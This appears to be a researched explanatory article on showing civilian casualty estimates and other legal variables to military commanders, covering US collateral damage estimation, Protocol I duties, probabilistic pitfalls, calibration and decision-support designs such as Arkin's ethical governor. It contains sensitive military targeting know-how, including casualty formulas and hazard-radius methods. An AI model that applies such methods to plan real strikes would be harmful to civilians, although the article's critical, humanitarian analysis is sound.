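# Showing expected civilian casualties and other ethical variables to the people who decide on lethal force

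## What would such a display show, and which decision would it inform?

Before many attacks, armed forces estimate how many civilians the attack is likely to kill or injure. Some researchers and software developers propose that military computer systems, including those that use artificial intelligence (AI), show these estimates to the decider, the person with the authority to approve or refuse the attack. The decider may be someone other than the operator at the screen. The systems would also show other ethically relevant variables, meaning facts or quantities that affect whether an attack is morally or legally acceptable, such as doubt about who is in the building.

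A commander might have to approve or refuse an air strike on an enemy headquarters in a city. Teaching slides by Van Hoofstat (2017) include a target card for nearly this situation. The card lists the target (a headquarters), the weapon (a Mk-82, a 500-pound bomb), the desired effect ("neutralize") and the entry "CDE: 5 (D:250, N:12)". CDE is collateral damage estimation, the formal military procedure for predicting unintended harm to civilians and civilian property, and 5 is the level at which planners estimate casualties. D and N almost certainly stand for day and night, so the planners expected about 250 civilian casualties from a daytime strike and 12 from a night strike. The card also carries the restriction "Night time attack only".

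The display would be roughly that card on a screen, with the figure labeled "expected civilian deaths". The commander sees the number 12 and has to decide whether to strike. The card gives the harm as a number but describes the military advantage only in a sentence about weakening a force that attacks civilians in Tripoli. Most of the protection for civilians in this example came from the hour chosen for the strike, which somebody had set before the card reached the commander.

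### From finding a target to assessing the strike

The United States and NATO plan most deliberate attacks through a cycle of six phases. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) describes the US version, and *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2017) describes NATO's. A student guide from the US Joint Targeting School places the commander's decision in phase 4, after a good deal of other work.

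1. The commander sets the objectives and the desired end state. No target exists yet, so there is no casualty figure to show, though the commander can already set limits on civilian harm.
2. Intelligence analysts find possible targets, identify them, rank them and build an electronic folder on each. In the United States, agencies such as the CIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency then vet the target. According to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*, a US manual requires at least minimal collateral damage considerations in the folder before vetting starts. A display could enter here, in front of analysts, long before the commander looks.
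3. Weapons specialists compare ways of attacking the target and estimate the effects of each. The formal US procedure for civilian harm is in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015), which also covers lists of places that forces may not strike and techniques for reducing damage. A screen in this phase could show the planner how the estimate changes with the bomb or the hour. This is where 250 can become 12.
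4. The commander approves or refuses, typically with advice from a legal adviser and a targeting board, and assigns forces to the approved strikes.
5. An aircrew, a gun crew or a drone operator carries out the strike. They may see things that the planners did not, such as a bus pulling up outside.
6. Analysts assess the result. A display is too late for the people under that bomb, but a record of predicted against actual harm is the only way to find out whether the estimates are any good.

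The specialist who works with the estimate in phase 3 is usually not the commander who decides in phase 4. By the time the estimate reaches the commander, staff may have reduced a screen full of assumptions to one line in a briefing.

Forces also attack targets that turn up at short notice. The usual sequence is then find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, and people must make the same judgements in much less time. Deliberate targeting can take weeks or months, while air defence crews may have seconds.

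### What the law asks of the decider

The main legal rules are in a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. According to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed. However, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, concluded from state practice that the proportionality rule is also customary law, in civil wars as well as wars between states. Customary law generally binds states even if they have not ratified the treaty.

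*Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), sets out the principle of distinction in Article 48. The parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct their operations only against military objectives. If it is unclear whether a person is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian" (Article 50). Article 52 makes a similar presumption for homes, schools and places of worship.

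Under the proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b), an attack is indiscriminate if it "may be expected to cause incidental loss of civilian life" that "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Injuries to civilians and damage to civilian objects also count, alone or in combination with deaths. The test concerns what the attacker could expect beforehand, which is why an estimate is relevant. The article gives no figure for "excessive", and whether any figure could define it is a separate dispute.

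Precautions in attack are a further duty, set out in Article 57. It starts with a general obligation of "constant care" to spare civilians. Those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must then:

- "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective;
- "take all feasible precautions in the choice of means and methods of attack", so as to avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it;
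- refrain from launching an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive.

Anyone conducting an attack must cancel or suspend it "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive. This duty is not limited to a particular rank, so it can fall on the crew as well as the commander. The attacker must give civilians effective advance warning unless circumstances do not permit it. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one likely to cause "the least danger to civilian lives and to civilian objects".

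These duties apply even when the attack would pass the proportionality test. Suppose that 12 expected civilian deaths would not be excessive for this headquarters, but a smaller bomb would do the same military job with three. A commander who approves the larger bomb may violate Article 57 even if the attack satisfies Article 51. A screen that showed only the number 12 would not show the commander that a less harmful option existed.

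### Explanations, variables and recommendations

A targeting screen can carry three quite different sorts of information, and arguments about military AI often run them together.

Such a display could show why the machine classified something as it did. Many modern AI systems are opaque, meaning people cannot fully trace how an input leads to an output. Explainable AI methods are meant to make the output or the reasoning understandable. Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, described two existing techniques: listing the factors that most influenced the result, and marking the decisive features in the raw data. For the headquarters, an explanation might highlight the antennas on the roof and the vehicles in the yard.

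A display can also show variables for the human to weigh, such as the casualty estimate, which covers who is likely to be near the building and what the bomb would do to them. The commander could not learn about the families next door from even a perfect explanation of how the software recognised the antennas.

The third is a recommendation, such as "strike after 22:00". A person or software has already weighed the considerations against each other, and the commander may not see how.

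Real outputs can mix these. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the ICRC, gives the example of a system that reports 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank and a threat, then advises hitting it with long-range artillery. The 85% is a variable because it measures uncertainty about the vehicle's identity, while the advice is a recommendation. The example includes no explanation and no information about civilians.

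Salmanowitz imagined a weapon that could report "target was not engaged because too many civilians were in the immediate area". This message is about civilian harm, but it is an explanation of a choice the machine has already made. To provide a variable instead, the system would have to give a person the number of civilians before anyone or anything decided.

Keeping the categories apart also shows how far some criticism reaches. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explainability mainly serves the engineers who design systems and trace faults in them. Soldiers, in his view, need to predict how a system will behave and work well with it, much as a handler works with a military dog without a full account of its reasoning. He adds that explanations may make users think mistakes less likely than they are. If he is right, the case for putting explanations on a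 commander's screen gets weaker. The case for the casualty figure stays where it was, since a commander who can predict the software perfectly still needs to know who lives next to the target. (His worry about false reassurance could well carry over to a precise-looking number, though.)

A casualty estimate does not need AI either. CICDE (2014), the French armed forces' joint doctrine centre, described its estimation method as "a decision-support tool, rather than a restrictive framework", which would also describe a printed table. Conventional software can calculate the estimate by fixed rules, so that the same building, bomb and hour always produce the same figure. A system may also use machine learning, in which software derives its own model from example data, for tasks such as counting people in drone footage. The screen could look identical in both cases, but the errors would differ.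 The ICRC warns that machine-learning systems are more prone to fail in ways that testing did not reveal.

### Is there still a human decision to inform?

The proposed displays are decision-support systems, which are software that gathers or analyses information or makes recommendations while a human decides. The ICRC report counts collateral damage estimation tools among these systems, along with software that recognises targets or models weapon effects.

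An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Wood notes that a weapon can meet this definition without sophisticated AI. Some missiles that home in on radar emissions meet it and have been in service for decades.

A display can inform a decision to attack only if a person can still act on it. Salmanowitz sorted weapons by the human role. With a homing munition, a person picks the target before launch, so a display can inform that choice. Missile defence systems can select and engage targets themselves while an operator watches and can step in. A display might help there if the operator can read it and react within seconds. Some loitering munitions search an area for a long time and attack what they find with no human involvement. The last human decision is then to launch, and a useful estimate would have to cover everything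 the weapon might hit over the whole area and flight time, which is far harder to predict than the casualties around one building at night. A figure that the weapon reports after the attack can help an investigation but comes too late to inform the decision to launch.

Requiring human approval does not guarantee enough time to deliberate either. Armies want decision-support systems largely for speed. Holland Michel cites one experiment in which a planning tool cut a 16-hour process to 20 minutes, and estimates that some targeting tasks could shrink from minutes to seconds. He also describes chains in which one program identifies a threat, another plans the response and a third picks the weapon, leaving a person to accept or reject the resulting plan. The commander in the opening case, shown the figure of 12 and given ten seconds, could do little except trust the figure. The ICRC therefore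 wants users to have time to deliberate and a way to check outputs against another source. It points out that slowing down, which soldiers call "tactical patience", is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties.

### What else the screen could show

The most obvious variable to display is expected civilian deaths, but the legal rules suggest several others. In the table below, the casualty figures and the choice of night over day come from Van Hoofstat's card. The other details are invented to complete the example.

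| Candidate variable | Where it matters in Protocol I | Example for the headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths and injuries | Articles 51(5)(b) and 57 | 250 casualties by day, 12 by night |
| Damage to homes, schools and hospitals | Articles 51(5)(b), 52 and 57 | A clinic across the street |
| Damage to the water supply | Articles 51(5)(b), 54 and 57 | A water main under the road |
| Doubt about identity | Articles 50, 52 and 57 | The last sighting of officers there is nine days old |
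| Less harmful alternatives | Article 57 | Night instead of day, a smaller bomb, a different command post |
| Possibility of a warning | Article 57 | Neighbours could leave, but so could the officers |
| Changes since the estimate | Article 57 | Families have moved into the basement |

Some of these variables are hard to show. The card gives "casualties" without separating the dead from the injured. Damage to a water main may harm people weeks later and streets away. Article 54 forbids attacks on drinking water for the purpose of denying it to civilians, while accidental damage to the main falls under the rules on proportionality and precautions. Doubt about identity affects whether the building is a lawful target at all, and a low casualty figure cannot make up for that doubt. The screen could also show the expected military advantage, since proportionality compares harm with advantage and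 a display of harm alone gives only half of the comparison.

The case for such a display assumes that a commander who sees these variables in time will decide better than the same commander would without them. "Better" has to be defined in testable terms, such as refusing more of the attacks that would cause excessive harm, choosing the less harmful option more often and calling off more strikes when the facts change, without rejecting lawful attacks for no good reason. An accurate figure does not guarantee better decisions, because the commander may overlook it. The commander may also approve a strike because the display shows 12 expected civilian casualties when the correct figure is 60.

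## How is an expected casualty figure calculated, and what does it leave out?

In the US method, a casualty estimate starts with the bomb being used, a map and the floor space of the buildings around the target. The fullest public description is CJCSI 3160.01B, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). Commands now use a later edition, 3160.01C, which Defense Daily reports is classified, so the current rules may differ in detail.

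*The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation*, by the law professor Gregory McNeal, gave the first scholarly account of the process. McNeal drew on public documents, mainly ones that the US government filed in a lawsuit over the targeting of Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American cleric. In *Guest Post*, he explained that he thought commentators on targeted killing were describing something quite different from what the military does. He concluded that the process dramatically reduces harm to civilians when staff follow it in pre-planned operations. That could be true even if the estimates are inaccurate, because the process leads planners to choose smaller bombs and safer hours, so his conclusion doesn't establish whether an estimate of 12 means that about 12 people will be hurt.

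### Five levels of analysis

Analysts work through up to five levels and stop at the first that gives a result of "low". At each level they look up a collateral effects radius, the distance within which a weapon poses more than a set risk to civilians. They draw that distance around the target to define a collateral hazard area. If the area contains no civilian building or other object of concern, the result is low, and the attack can go ahead under that level's restrictions. Otherwise they move to the next level, where more specific assumptions usually shrink the area.

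1. A single radius covers nearly every conventional weapon in the US inventory. Analysts also look for human shields, chemical hazards and buildings with both military and civilian uses. A low result here puts no restriction on the choice of weapon.
2. The radius covers precision-guided weapons only. Analysts who are considering unguided bombs or artillery skip this level.
3. Analysts use the radius for a particular warhead and fuze.
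4. They take account of how the neighbouring buildings are constructed. Bombs must normally explode underground or inside the target, so that earth or walls absorb the fragments.
5. They estimate the number of civilian casualties.

Only level 5 produces a number. A strike that passes at level 3 has no casualty estimate, so a blank on the commander's screen would mean that nothing of concern stood inside a circle. People outside the circle can still be hurt. At the first three levels, the circle ends where a standing, unprotected person has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. If 50 people stood just beyond the line, each with a 9% risk, an average of 4.5 would suffer serious wounds. (This is close to the worst case, since the tables round the radii up.)

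The radius also has to allow for bombs that miss. Analysts combine the delivery error, which is how far the weapon may land from its aimpoint, with the location error, which is how far the target's recorded position may be from its true one. Each error is the radius of a circle that should contain 90% of cases, and the total is the square root of the sum of their squares. With a delivery error of 6 metres and a location error of 8 metres, the total is √(6² + 8²) = 10 metres. Roughly one weapon in ten would still land more than 10 metres from the target.

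Planners can often shrink the hazard area by setting the bomb to explode underground, moving the aimpoint, choosing another direction of approach or taking account of walls that shield a neighbour. Some changes to the attack move the danger to other people. A shell that bursts in the air, for example, does less damage to buildings, but its fragments are more dangerous to anyone outdoors.

### From floor space to casualties

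At level 5, analysts list every civilian building that the radius reaches. They multiply length by width by the number of floors, then estimate what fraction of the building is affected, to the nearest 5%. Next they look up how many people such a building usually holds per 1,000 square feet. The population table has rows for different kinds of housing and for schools, hospitals, restaurants and so on. It has separate columns for day, night and special events. The last input is a casualty factor, which is either 1.0 or 0.25. The formula is:

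casualty estimate = (affected square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

Suppose an apartment block stands next to the enemy headquarters. It has four floors, each 50 by 40 feet, for a total of 8,000 square feet, and the radius covers half of it. The invented population table gives six people per 1,000 square feet at night and two by day, so the affected half holds 24 people at night and eight by day.

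If the building reaches into the inner half of the radius, the casualty factor is 1.0 and the estimate is 24 casualties at night. If only the outer half touches the building, the factor is 0.25 and the estimate is six. For a building that barely reaches the inner half, moving the aimpoint by a metre could therefore cut the estimate from 24 to six, although the real danger would hardly change.

Analysts add up the casualty estimates for the buildings, any human shields and any specialist estimates for floods or chemical plumes, then round up. They compare the totals for day, night and special events with the casualty cut-off value, the expected toll above which a strike needs approval from a higher authority. (The Pentagon dropped these values from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily.) Under the 2015 rules, analysts add the words "Night attack only" when the day estimate is over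 the limit and the night estimate is not. This rule probably explains the same restriction on Van Hoofstat's headquarters card. If the planners followed the US rule, their limit was at least 12 and below 250.

Several steps in the method tend to overestimate casualties. The population densities are standard maximums, analysts may base the radius on the weakest building nearby, and the final total is rounded up to a whole number. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say the estimate should "never be portrayed as a precise 'casualty count.'" The estimate also includes the injured, so labelling it "expected civilian deaths" would change its meaning.

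### Bugsplat, its successors and AI

Staff can do this arithmetic on paper or with software. The best-known program, the Collateral Damage Estimation Tool, nicknamed "Bugsplat", uses imagery and other data to estimate likely civilian harm. An earlier edition of the instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), named two authorised programs, the Joint Automated Deep Operations Coordination System and the Fast Assessment Strike Tool-Collateral Damage.

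Other US tools combine more of the steps. With the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine and the Digital Precision Strike Suite's collateral damage tool, staff can locate a target, measure its coordinates, choose a weapon, estimate the damage and produce the graphic for the file. This saves time and prevents arithmetic errors, but it does not correct any errors in the population table.

AI could improve that input. The 2015 instruction already lets analysts replace the table's figure with better local information, including "pattern of life" data (a record of who comes and goes at a place over time). Gathering this data takes many hours of watching. Software that counts people in drone video could gather it for far more buildings and keep the count current until the strike. It could also count passers-by, whom the standard method ignores unless their presence is predictable.

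Counting people indoors is harder, because an overhead camera cannot see them. The software would have to subtract the number of people who left from the number who went in. Suppose that 200 people enter the apartment block during a day and 176 leave, so 24 remain. If the software misses 5% of the arrivals and none of the departures, it counts 190 in and 176 out, and reports 14. The small tracking error leaves ten of the 24 people out of the estimate. A head count also does not distinguish civilians from combatants.

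### Why an average of 2.4 deaths can mislead

In statistics, an expected number is the average result over many repetitions. The US worksheet multiplies a standard density by one of two fixed factors, so its result is not strictly an expected number. A display labelled "expected civilian deaths" would need probabilities, which AI systems could in principle supply.

Suppose surveillance shows that the affected part of the apartment block is empty on four nights out of five. There is then a 20% chance that 24 civilians are inside tonight. If the bomb would give each of them a 50% chance of dying, the expected number of deaths is 0.2 × 24 × 0.5 = 2.4.

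None of the likely outcomes tonight is close to the expected 2.4 deaths. There is an 80% chance that the block is empty and nobody dies. If the residents are at home, about 12 of them die. In that case, if each person's survival is independent of the others', the toll would be between 7 and 17 about 98% of the time. The chance of exactly two or three deaths is about 3 in 100,000.

The strike is well below a commander's limit of five expected deaths, but it has about a 20% chance of killing more than five civilians. In another building, three night watchmen are certain to be present, and each has an 80% chance of dying. The expected figure is again 2.4 deaths, but that strike can kill at most three civilians. A screen that showed only the average would display the same number for both strikes.

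The assumption of independence also matters. If the block is equally likely to collapse and kill everyone inside or to stay up and kill no one, the expectation is still 2.4, but there is now a 10% chance of 24 deaths and a 90% chance of none. The risk of exceeding five has halved, while the likely toll in the bad case has doubled. People in one building share its roof and walls, so the truth probably lies between the two versions.

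### If the building is not the headquarters

The figure of 2.4 covers only the neighbours. Planners also expect the bomb to kill 20 people inside the headquarters, but they leave them out of the civilian total because they count them as fighters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they have the wrong building and these 20 people are civilians. That adds 0.1 × 20 = 2 expected civilian deaths, for a total of 4.4.

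If the identification error has no connection with whether the neighbours are at home, there are four possible results:

| Is the target the headquarters? | Are the neighbours at home? | Probability | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Yes | No | 72% | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 18% | About 12 |
| No | No | 8% | 20 |
| No | Yes | 2% | About 32 |

The chance of more than five civilian deaths has risen from about 20% to 28%. The average is still within the limit of five, and would stay within it unless the chance of misidentification rose above 13%.

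Planners calculate the usual figure, 2.4 in this example, by assuming that the target is what they believe it to be. The figure is correct on that assumption, but a commander who reads it as the strike's total risk to civilians overlooks nearly half of the expected deaths.

This kind of error seems to matter a great deal in practice. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that, according to recent feedback from operations, "most collateral damage incidents result from target misidentification." The statement appears in the manual for a calculation that starts only once the target has been identified. They gave no figures, so it reflects what the military believed at the time rather than how often the error happened.

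The first question in the 2009 method was whether the attacker could positively identify the target. By 2015 the Joint Chiefs had rewritten the question because they did not regard identification as primarily the job of the analyst who estimates the damage. This division of labour is reasonable, since other specialists know more about the target. But the 2009 edition defines positive identification as "reasonable certainty" and not as a probability, so an analyst who wanted to include the risk of misidentification would have no number to use in the calculation.

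Adding the two expected deaths to the total solves only part of the problem. If the building is not the headquarters, it is not a lawful target, there are no fighters in it, and striking it brings no military advantage. A commander who saw only a total of 4.4 could not tell how much of it came from doubt about the neighbours and how much from doubt about the target.

### Other harm outside the calculation

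An expected casualty figure can rest on old information. The Joint Chiefs call collateral damage estimates "perishable", but their 2009 rules allowed analysts to use images up to 90 days old, or 180 days with a waiver if there was no sign of change in the area. In a war, population tables can go out of date faster than that. A table may list a school's density at night as near zero when 300 displaced people are sleeping in its classrooms.

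The method leaves out people whose presence analysts cannot predict with reasonable certainty, such as pedestrians and people in passing cars, so a strike beside a busy road can have a low casualty estimate. The Joint Chiefs expect planners to watch for gatherings and avoid them where possible.

The calculation assumes the weapon works properly, so it doesn't account for a failed guidance system. It also leaves out secondary explosions, such as when a bomb sets off stored ammunition or a fuel tank. This is true even if the commander is attacking a building because it is full of explosives. The Joint Chiefs explain that nobody can measure or predict secondary explosions consistently. That is a fair reason not to give an exact number, but leaving them out treats their effect as zero, which is also a guess.

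The 2015 rules do not require an estimate for tank guns and other ground weapons that fire directly at a target, or for aircraft cannon and similar direct-fire weapons of up to 105 millimetres. The legal duties still apply to those attacks, but a display that depended on the standard estimate would have no casualty figure to show for them.

The casualty formula is based on the number of people in a building, so it handles most indirect harm poorly, including deaths from lost services. Civilian power lines are protected objects under the US rules, but a strike that would damage one is rated "CDE 5 Low" if there is no other civilian concern nearby. A pylon has no occupants, so the formula gives no deaths, even if a hospital loses power a week later. Floods and chemical releases are exceptions, because specialists estimate the casualties and analysts add them to the total.

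Maathuis and Cools (2025) tried to represent this kind of harm in *Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations*. Their model is for attacks on an enemy's AI systems, including cyberattacks. It records the duration, spread, severity and likelihood of a disruption. In their demonstration, an attack on a military system also disrupts hospitals that use the same computing infrastructure.

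They tested the idea on one imaginary case, so there is no evidence yet about its accuracy. One of their rules also shows how a more detailed model can leave out a risk. It calls for measures to reduce the harm only if the harm would be "severe" and its probability is at least 75%. A 20% chance of killing 12 people would not trigger the rule, even if those deaths were rated "severe".

**Civilians counted as fighters.** Planners can identify the right building but mistake civilians inside it for fighters. Suppose the target is the headquarters, but five of the 20 people inside are civilian cleaners and relatives. If the bomb kills everyone there, the estimate has left out five civilian deaths. Including them raises the expectation from 2.4 to 7.4, which is over the limit. Even a perfect model of the explosion would not correct this error, because it comes from how planners classify people.

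The commander sees an expected casualty figure for each strike, but not the total over many strikes. If a force carried out 100 strikes like the one on the headquarters, each with 2.4 expected civilian deaths and independent of the others, it should expect 240 civilian deaths, even though every strike would pass a limit of five. The actual total would usually fall between about 140 and 340. The average is a poor guide to the result of any one strike, but adding up the averages gives a good estimate of civilian deaths over a whole campaign.

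These omissions mostly lower the estimate, while the standard maximum densities and the rounding raise it. The published method does not show which effect is larger. Which is larger could easily differ between an empty suburb, where the tables put too many people in each house, and a city full of displaced families.

### What calibration would require

Casualty estimates are calibrated if the predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes happen over many strikes. For example, when analysts give a 20% chance of more than five civilian deaths, more than five civilians die in about 20% of those strikes. One strike can't show whether an estimate was right. Even if 12 civilians die, the 20% may have been correct.

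The force would have to save each estimate before the strike, with its date, its inputs and the probabilities behind it, and then find out what happened after all the strikes or a random sample of them. Investigating only the strikes that produced complaints would miss unreported deaths and the many strikes in which nobody died. The estimate and the count would also have to cover the same kinds of harm over the same period. A prediction of deaths and injuries on the day of the attack cannot be checked against a count of deaths over the following month.

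Checking casualty estimates would take time even with good records. Suppose analysts assign a 20% chance of more than five deaths to each of 100 strikes. If they are right, between 12 and 28 of the strikes will usually kill more than five people. A true rate of 25% would often produce a number in the same range, so 100 strikes could not reliably reveal the error. A force would need many more cases to test its estimates for schools, apartment blocks and offices separately.

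Using the estimates to choose strikes can also make the approved strikes kill more civilians than expected. Suppose there are four possible attacks, two that would kill four civilians each and two that would kill eight each. In each pair, analysts underestimate one attack by three deaths and overestimate the other by three, so their estimates are one and seven for the first pair and five and eleven for the second. With a limit of five, the commander approves only the attacks with estimates of one and five. Their combined estimate is six deaths, but they kill 12 people. A later check of the approved strikes would find twice the estimated toll, even though the estimates for all four attacks were right on average.

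The comparison has to include strikes on misidentified targets. If investigators exclude them as intelligence failures, they test only whether the estimate is accurate when the target is correct. Investigators also need their own evidence about who was killed. Otherwise they may list the 20 people in the building as fighters because the planners did, and the estimate will look accurate even though all 20 were civilians.

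Defense Daily quotes the argument that recalibration could correct estimates that are systematically too low, and that correcting estimates that are too high would give commanders more freedom to act. It also reports that the Pentagon considers the process rigorous and says it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes. Weapons tests can improve the estimated radius of a bomb's effects, but they don't show how many people were in the apartments. Because the current edition is classified, outsiders cannot check whether the updates compare predicted civilian casualties with actual ones.

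## Which displays have been proposed or built, and how do they work?

Software that estimates civilian harm can show the result to a person or act on it directly. An early design by Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, mostly acted on it directly. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a program that checks each lethal action a robot is about to take and blocks any that break the rules. Arkin's group also designed a "responsibility advisor" for the people who send the robot out.

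### Arkin's governor and responsibility advisor

The governor sits between the software that chooses the robot's behaviour and the hardware that carries it out. It works from a list of constraints, each of which is a prohibition or an obligation and has a source, a plain-English description and a logical formula. One prohibition protects cultural property. Its formula is true when the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark, and the robot may not fire while the formula is true.

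Prohibitions from the laws of war stay in the robot's memory from one mission to the next. The rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders about when it may or must shoot, go into a separate memory for each mission. The governor then works through these steps:

1. It confirms that the robot has authority to use lethal force, that there is a military need for it and that a human has accepted responsibility.
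2. It checks the identification. The robot's sensors assign each possible target to a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, with a degree of certainty. If the certainty is below a threshold that people set before the mission, the robot may not fire, but it can move to get a better look.
3. It tests every active prohibition, and a single violation stops the attack. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor tells friendly forces to take a prisoner.
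4. It tests the obligations. At least one must apply, because the robot may fire only when the mission's rules require it to.
5. It searches for a weapon and a firing position that would keep collateral damage acceptably low. If it finds them, the robot attacks.

Step 5 contains the calculation closest to a casualty estimate. The program starts with the most effective weapon and considers every position from which it would neutralise the target. It discards positions that break a prohibition, calculates the harm from each remaining position (called "carnage" in the published outline) and keeps the lowest result. If that result is acceptable for a target of this military importance, the search ends. Otherwise the program tries a less effective weapon, and reports failure if none is left.

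Suppose the target is the headquarters, and an aircraft could drop a 500-pound bomb from three positions, with 9, 12 and 18 expected casualties. The position with 9 breaks a prohibition, so the program keeps the one with 12. If up to 15 casualties are acceptable for this target, the program stops there, without checking a smaller bomb that would also destroy the headquarters but with only three expected casualties.

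Choosing the larger bomb could therefore violate the duty to take precautions. Elsewhere in the report, Arkin and colleagues describe a broader search that minimises collateral damage, so the early stop may be a simplification in the published outline. A programmer could fix the early stop by making the program test every weapon before choosing. It is harder to decide in advance how much harm is too much for each kind of target, and someone must do that before the algorithm can run.

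When the governor blocks an attack, it notifies the operator and lists the constraints that the attack would have broken, but the algorithm does not require anyone to see the estimate of 12 when the governor permits an attack. Arkin and colleagues built a prototype in a robot simulator. They called accurate target identification a "major assumption" of their work, so the simulation could not show whether a real robot would identify its targets accurately.

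The responsibility advisor has a screen that people use mainly before the mission. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009), the operator first confirms the date of their training and accepts any changes to the prohibitions since then. The screen then lists every obligation that authorises lethal force. Explanations for each mission must cover why force is necessary, how the robot identifies combatants and how it will keep its response proportionate. The operator ticks a box for each obligation, reads what expert ethicists thought of similar past missions, and gives a final authorisation.

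Only a human can override a prohibition on the robot. Arkin and colleagues would reserve overrides for what the philosopher Michael Walzer called an "imminent catastrophe". The system warns the person of the consequences, and the person must explicitly accept responsibility.

The advisor shows the operator the rules for every attack the robot might make on the mission, but not who is at risk in any one of them. An operator could therefore approve the method for limiting collateral damage without seeing the number 12 or 250. Arkin and colleagues demonstrated the advisor on a military scenario. The demonstration showed that the software runs, but not whether operators read the explanations before ticking the boxes. Arkin later told Robohub that his group had also developed an "intervening" version of the governor for health care.

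### Maathuis's work on cyberattacks and proportionality

Clara Maathuis, a researcher at the Open University of the Netherlands, has designed systems to help people judge the effects of military operations, particularly cyberattacks. Malicious software spreads through connections between computers, so planners cannot predict the damage from distance to the target. A hospital that shares a data centre with the target may be in more danger than the house next door.

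In *On Explainable AI Solutions for Targeting in Cyber Military Operations*, Maathuis proposed a framework for explaining AI systems to the people who build them and the commanders who use them. It separates the model that makes an assessment from the interface that explains it. A commander could use the interface to ask why the model chose one option over another, how to correct an error, or when the model is likely to fail.

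In her main example, the system estimates the collateral damage and military advantage of a cyberattack, then declares the attack proportional or disproportional. This verdict is a recommendation, and the commander can ask for the reasons behind it. The framework seems to allow the interface either to show the two estimates as well or to show only the verdict and its reasons. Seeing the estimates would let the commander weigh them independently and perhaps disagree, while without them the commander would have to start from the machine's conclusion. She based the framework on a review of existing research, so it includes no evidence about how commanders would respond.

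*Trustworthy Human-Autonomy Teaming for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (Maathuis, 2024) presents a definition and a design framework for teams in which people and autonomous systems assess proportionality together. Maathuis used Value Sensitive Design, a method for building ethical values into a technology from the start.

The 2025 model by Maathuis and Cools, for attacks on an enemy's AI systems, is more concrete. It is an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and relationships from which software can draw logical conclusions. They define it as a set of four components, (C, A, R, I):

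- C is the set of classes, such as the target system, the military operation, the method of attack and its effects.
- A is the set of attributes, such as the accuracy of the enemy's AI or the degree of damage to civilian data.
- R is the set of relationships, for example between an attack and the effect it produces, or between an assessment and the human responsible for it.
- I is the set of individual cases, such as one particular enemy system and one particular piece of malicious software.

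In their imaginary case with hospitals on shared computers, a state plans to attack an enemy's decision-support system through an unpatched software flaw. The enemy has labelled its data badly, so civilian data is hard to separate from military data, and the data quality score is only 0.45. One rule flags a risk when this score is 0.5 or lower and the attack would cause collateral damage, so the system alerts the human decision-maker.

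A second rule, the one with the 75% threshold, then applies. In this case, the possible harm is severe and has a probability of 0.81, so the system calls for measures to reduce it. The attackers could, for example, wait until the civilian systems can be temporarily disconnected from the target.

The commander can trace the alert and the advice back to the scores that triggered them, which is an advantage over an opaque model. But the example supplies the probability of 0.81 without showing how an analyst would arrive at it instead of 0.6, and the rules only compare it with a threshold. An auditor could follow every step of the logic without knowing whether the probability was right. The commander also gets no estimate of how many patients might be harmed. The evaluation did not involve real commanders.

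### Three screens for operators

Other developers have designed screens for people who watch live images. Athena AI is targeting software from a small Australian company of the same name. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company and its partners developed it. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German defence electronics company HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, includes a submarine interface. *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (Osswald, Bartolosch and colleagues, 2023) presents a simulation for the Future Combat Air System, a European project that was then planned to gradually replace aircraft such as the Eurofighter from 2040.

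| | Athena AI | Submarine interface | Combat aircraft demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the person see? | Alerts about people and objects that may not be attacked, blast damage probability, AI confidence | Confidence in the ship's classification, consequences of a mistake, heatmaps | Detected targets and a heatmap |
| Where do the values come from? | An image classifier and a set of legal and ethical rules | A ship classifier, plus the ship's range, course and speed | Target recognition software running on synthetic video |
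| Does it recommend or block? | It warns against attacking protected people and objects, and the human decides | It asks for more information, and the human decides | It proposes targets, and the human confirms, rejects or investigates |
| Did users test it? | An evaluation was planned or under way, with no results reported | No user test reported | It collects users' reactions, with no results reported |

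**Athena AI** is software that looks for non-combatants, protected symbols, and signs of surrender or injury, and alerts the operator when it finds a person or object that must not be attacked. Its developers had in mind situations such as a vehicle driving through a city, where the people and buildings at risk change from one second to the next.

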